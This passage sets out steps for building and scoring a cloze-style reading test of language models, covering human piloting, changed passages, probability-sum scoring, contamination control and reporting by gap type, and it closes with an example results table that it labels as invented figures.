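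2. **Try them on people.** Show about 30 readers the sentence alone and another 30 the whole passage. Keep a cross-sentence gap only if most fail in the first group and most succeed in the second. Save all their answers.
3. **List the acceptable words.** Have two judges go through the readers' answers without seeing any model's output, and a third settle disagreements.
4. **Run the model on several versions.** Give it the sentence alone, the whole passage, and a passage that differs just enough to change the answer. If there are options, also give it the options with no text at all. Add a simple baseline that repeats a recent noun or matches neighbouring words.
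5. **Score the meaning.** Add up the probabilities of all the acceptable words before taking the logarithm. If "vase" has 0.6 and "ornament" 0.3, the loss is −ln 0.9, or 0.11 nats, whereas exact-word scoring would give 0.51. When a word consists of several tokens, multiply their probabilities first. For a chatbot that gives no probabilities, ask for one word and check it against the list.
6. **Add unseen texts.** Write new passages, or use texts published after the model's training ended, and compare the scores with those on older texts of similar difficulty. Keep some passages private for later models. Put a unique string of characters in any public file so that developers can find it and leave it out of training.
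7. **Report each type of gap separately, with its uncertainty.** Since the same gaps appear with and without context, count the gaps that change. If 60 of 200 gaps succeed only with the passage and 4 only without it, the gain is 28 points, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 21 to 35 if the gaps are independent.

The results might look like this, with invented figures.

| Type of gap | Sentence alone | Whole passage | Changed passage |
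|---|---|---|---|
| Own sentence ("up") | 96% | 97% | Does not apply |
| Word from another sentence ("vase") | 8% | 95% | 91% |
| Inference about the situation ("passport") | 12% | 84% | 47% |
| Outside knowledge (the Titanic) | 78% | 79% | Does not apply |

With equal numbers of each type, this model would score 89 per cent on whole passages, but that figure alone would not show the most interesting result. The model can track which object fell even when the story changes. On gaps like the one in the deep cloze test, it does well with the original story but gets fewer than half right when the woman's destination changes. Before concluding that the model relies on shortcuts, the researcher should check that people can still fill the changed gaps. If they can, the next test should contain more gaps of that type and fewer like "up".
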